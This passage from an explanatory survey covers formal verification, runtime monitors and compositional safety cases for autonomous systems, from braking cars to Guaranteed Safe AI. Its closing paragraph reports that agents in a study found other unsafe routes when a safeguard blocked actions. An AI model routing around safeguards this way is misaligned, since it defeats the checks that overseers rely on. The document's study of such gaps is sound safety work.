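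*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which monitors were useful even before deployment. A robot arm on a spacecraft has to grasp a piece of debris without colliding with it. The engineers wrote 20 formal requirements, verified parts of the system in Dafny and monitored it while it ran. The monitors detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. Tests with real hardware also revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

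### Benchmarks for whole systems

Competitions have helped verifiers improve, but none yet covers the whole chain. VNN-COMP covers only networks. The neural-control category of ARCH-COMP, whose latest results Sasaki and colleagues report, adds the physics but not the camera. Neither tests whether a tool can connect a network's contract to a system requirement or recheck a design after an update.

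Zheng and colleagues propose directly measuring, among other things, whether components satisfy their contracts, whether uncertainty passes correctly from one component to the next, and whether a monitor's intervention keeps the system safe. They describe this as a research objective, so it is not yet a benchmark.

A braking benchmark could start with a simulator, a camera network, the controller's code and a requirement on the car. Like SoundnessBench, it could contain planted faults. One version might omit the guarantee that an estimate arrives every 0.1 s, and another might include a retrained network whose estimates are 9 m off at dusk. The benchmark would score tools on finding these faults, proving the sound versions and repeating as little work as possible after each change.

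Robotics offers some possible starting points. Farrell and colleagues describe a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, in a simulated warehouse with a floor robot, a robot hanging from the ceiling, four automated vehicles and a choice of sensors. One team added a monitor that checks the distance between the hanging robot and a human worker. Everyone can study the same warehouse, but teams compete on how well their robots complete tasks, so someone would have to add a scoring system for proofs.

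Running such tests costs money. The VNN-COMP organisers pay to rent machines, and in 2026 they published their evaluation software so that teams could test tools on their own servers first. Simulating whole systems would probably take even more computing time.

### The ALC toolchain

Vanderbilt University's ALC toolchain shows what an integrated environment could look like. It was developed for Assured Autonomy, a programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Engineers could use a single environment to draw a system's architecture, collect training data, train, evaluate and verify networks, and write a safety case. Integration matters for retraining, because a record of which data produced each network also shows which evidence belongs to that network.

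Assured Autonomy also produced a demanding case study, an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable along the seabed. The vehicle has no GPS, little communication and only sonar for sensing, and ocean currents push it off course. According to Farrell and colleagues, its developers broke the mission down into a structured safety argument. They verified both the networks that interpret sonar images and some aspects of the control loop, used simulations to validate their models, and recalculated the vehicle's reachable states during operation to account for uncertain surroundings.

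The safety argument combined these pieces but did not turn them into one proof. The claim that the vehicle avoids obstacles is supported by a verified sonar network, simulations and models of the current, and an error in any of them could undermine the claim. ScenicProver's combination rules are meant to fill this gap, although so far only in simulation.

ALC did not become a common tool chain. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues, who include Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt, still describe assurance practices as fragmented. Maintenance may be one reason, because an integrated environment has to be updated whenever the verifiers, simulators and training libraries it connects change, and research funding usually ends before that work does. Stable formats such as VNN-LIB would reduce the work, because a new verifier could replace an old one without changes to the rest of the tool chain.

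### Plans for a complete approach

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out one of the best-known plans. It has three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. Seshia and colleagues posed the same question with their S, E and Φ, but without requiring a checkable proof. The newer plan differs mainly in ambition, since it is meant to extend to very capable AI systems.

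The British research agency ARIA took up these ideas in its Safeguarded AI programme, which began with a budget of £59 million. The original plan was to build tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI systems to produce solutions with proofs, and try them out in areas such as energy networks. A general-purpose AI would help design a system, but whether to use the design would depend on a separate, checkable proof.

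The Foundation Model Assurance Stack (October 2026), by Zheng and colleagues, stays closer to existing engineering. The stack has three pillars (architecture, testing and verification) above a Simplex layer that uses their results during operation. Large AI models may interpret a scene or suggest a specification, but they do not control the vehicle directly. The testing pillar includes TARGET, which uses a language model to translate traffic rules into a small formal language. Conventional software then checks the translation and turns it into simulated driving tests. SAFE does the same with accident reports, including sketches of the road.

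Zheng and colleagues also suggest that researchers begin with tasks where a program can check the result, such as translating code or proposing a contract. Researchers would then combine contracts, tests and monitors across realistic systems, and move on to vehicles for which engineers keep the safety case up to date during operation. Direct verification of large models would come last. The stack is a research agenda, so no results yet show how well its parts work together.

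International meetings in Singapore in 2025 and 2026 produced broader lists of priorities for AI safety research. The 2025 list has a separate heading for quantitative and formal verification, but states that current methods cannot provide strong assurances about the most advanced AI systems. The 2026 list, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also describes these methods as impractical for such systems at present. It mentions building systems from smaller verified components as one way forward, but does not propose a particular tool chain.

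### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that these plans can't work because AI models are too large to verify, the specifications people can write are too weak, and nobody can model the physical world well enough for a proof to mean much. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's *Formal Verification is Overrated* are prominent examples of the sceptical view.

Model size is a serious obstacle to verifying an entire network. Leading language models are far larger than the networks in VNN-COMP, and their inputs and outputs are much harder to describe.

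However, a compositional proof may need very little from the network. If two of three sensors are reliable, the median of the three readings is accurate whatever the camera network outputs. Under the Airlock, an agent's tool calls satisfy the contract even if the agent is malicious. Zheng and colleagues accept that full verification of general-purpose models is "technically remote", but argue that it should not be required before these models are used in systems that other parts can keep safe.

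Switching to a safe fallback is a good solution when one exists. A car can brake, and a payment system can refuse a payment. A model that gives medical advice has no equivalent, because refusing to answer might also harm a patient who needs urgent treatment. Even where a fallback exists, a system that uses it constantly is of little use.

Much existing work verifies weak specifications. A network can pass a local robustness check and still miss every pedestrian. Composition improves on this by letting engineers start from a requirement on the whole system and calculate what each part must do. The estimator's 5 m limit is useful because it comes from the car's stopping distance.

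Somebody still has to state the requirement for the whole system. "Do not mislead the patient" is much harder to formalise than "stop before the obstacle", and splitting the system into parts does not make it any easier. Zheng and colleagues propose specifications that people keep revising, with links from each requirement to its tests, proofs and monitors. This would help engineers add a missing requirement once they knew about it, but they might not discover it was missing until the first accident.

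The objection about the physical world is the hardest to answer. It is strongest when the effects of an action are poorly understood, such as when someone wants to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people. Engineers understand the physics of a braking car well. They can measure the road's grip and use conservative assumptions for the rest of the model, though this causes some false alarms.

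Contracts also make assumptions about the world explicit, so engineers can test or monitor each one. But dividing a system into parts creates a risk, because the parts can affect each other in ways that no contract mentions. The contracts for distance, control and braking may all look correct even if a camera's heater drains the battery that powers the brakes. Other systems can also break an assumption. A car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. Tests of the complete system can reveal such problems, so they are still needed alongside a compositional proof.

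Zheng and colleagues concede that design-time evidence can never fully cover an open environment, and they rely on monitors and a verified fallback to handle the gap. Engineers in other fields also work with approximate models. Bridges, for example, rarely collapse even though their designers have no perfect model of the wind.

Unlike a bridge, a capable agent trying to complete a task may find a way around its safety margins that the model of the world left out. The transaction agents in the "verifier tax" study likewise found other unsafe routes when a safeguard blocked some of their actions. A model that is good enough for a braking controller may therefore be inadequate for an agent that can choose from thousands of actions, even if both proofs are correct.
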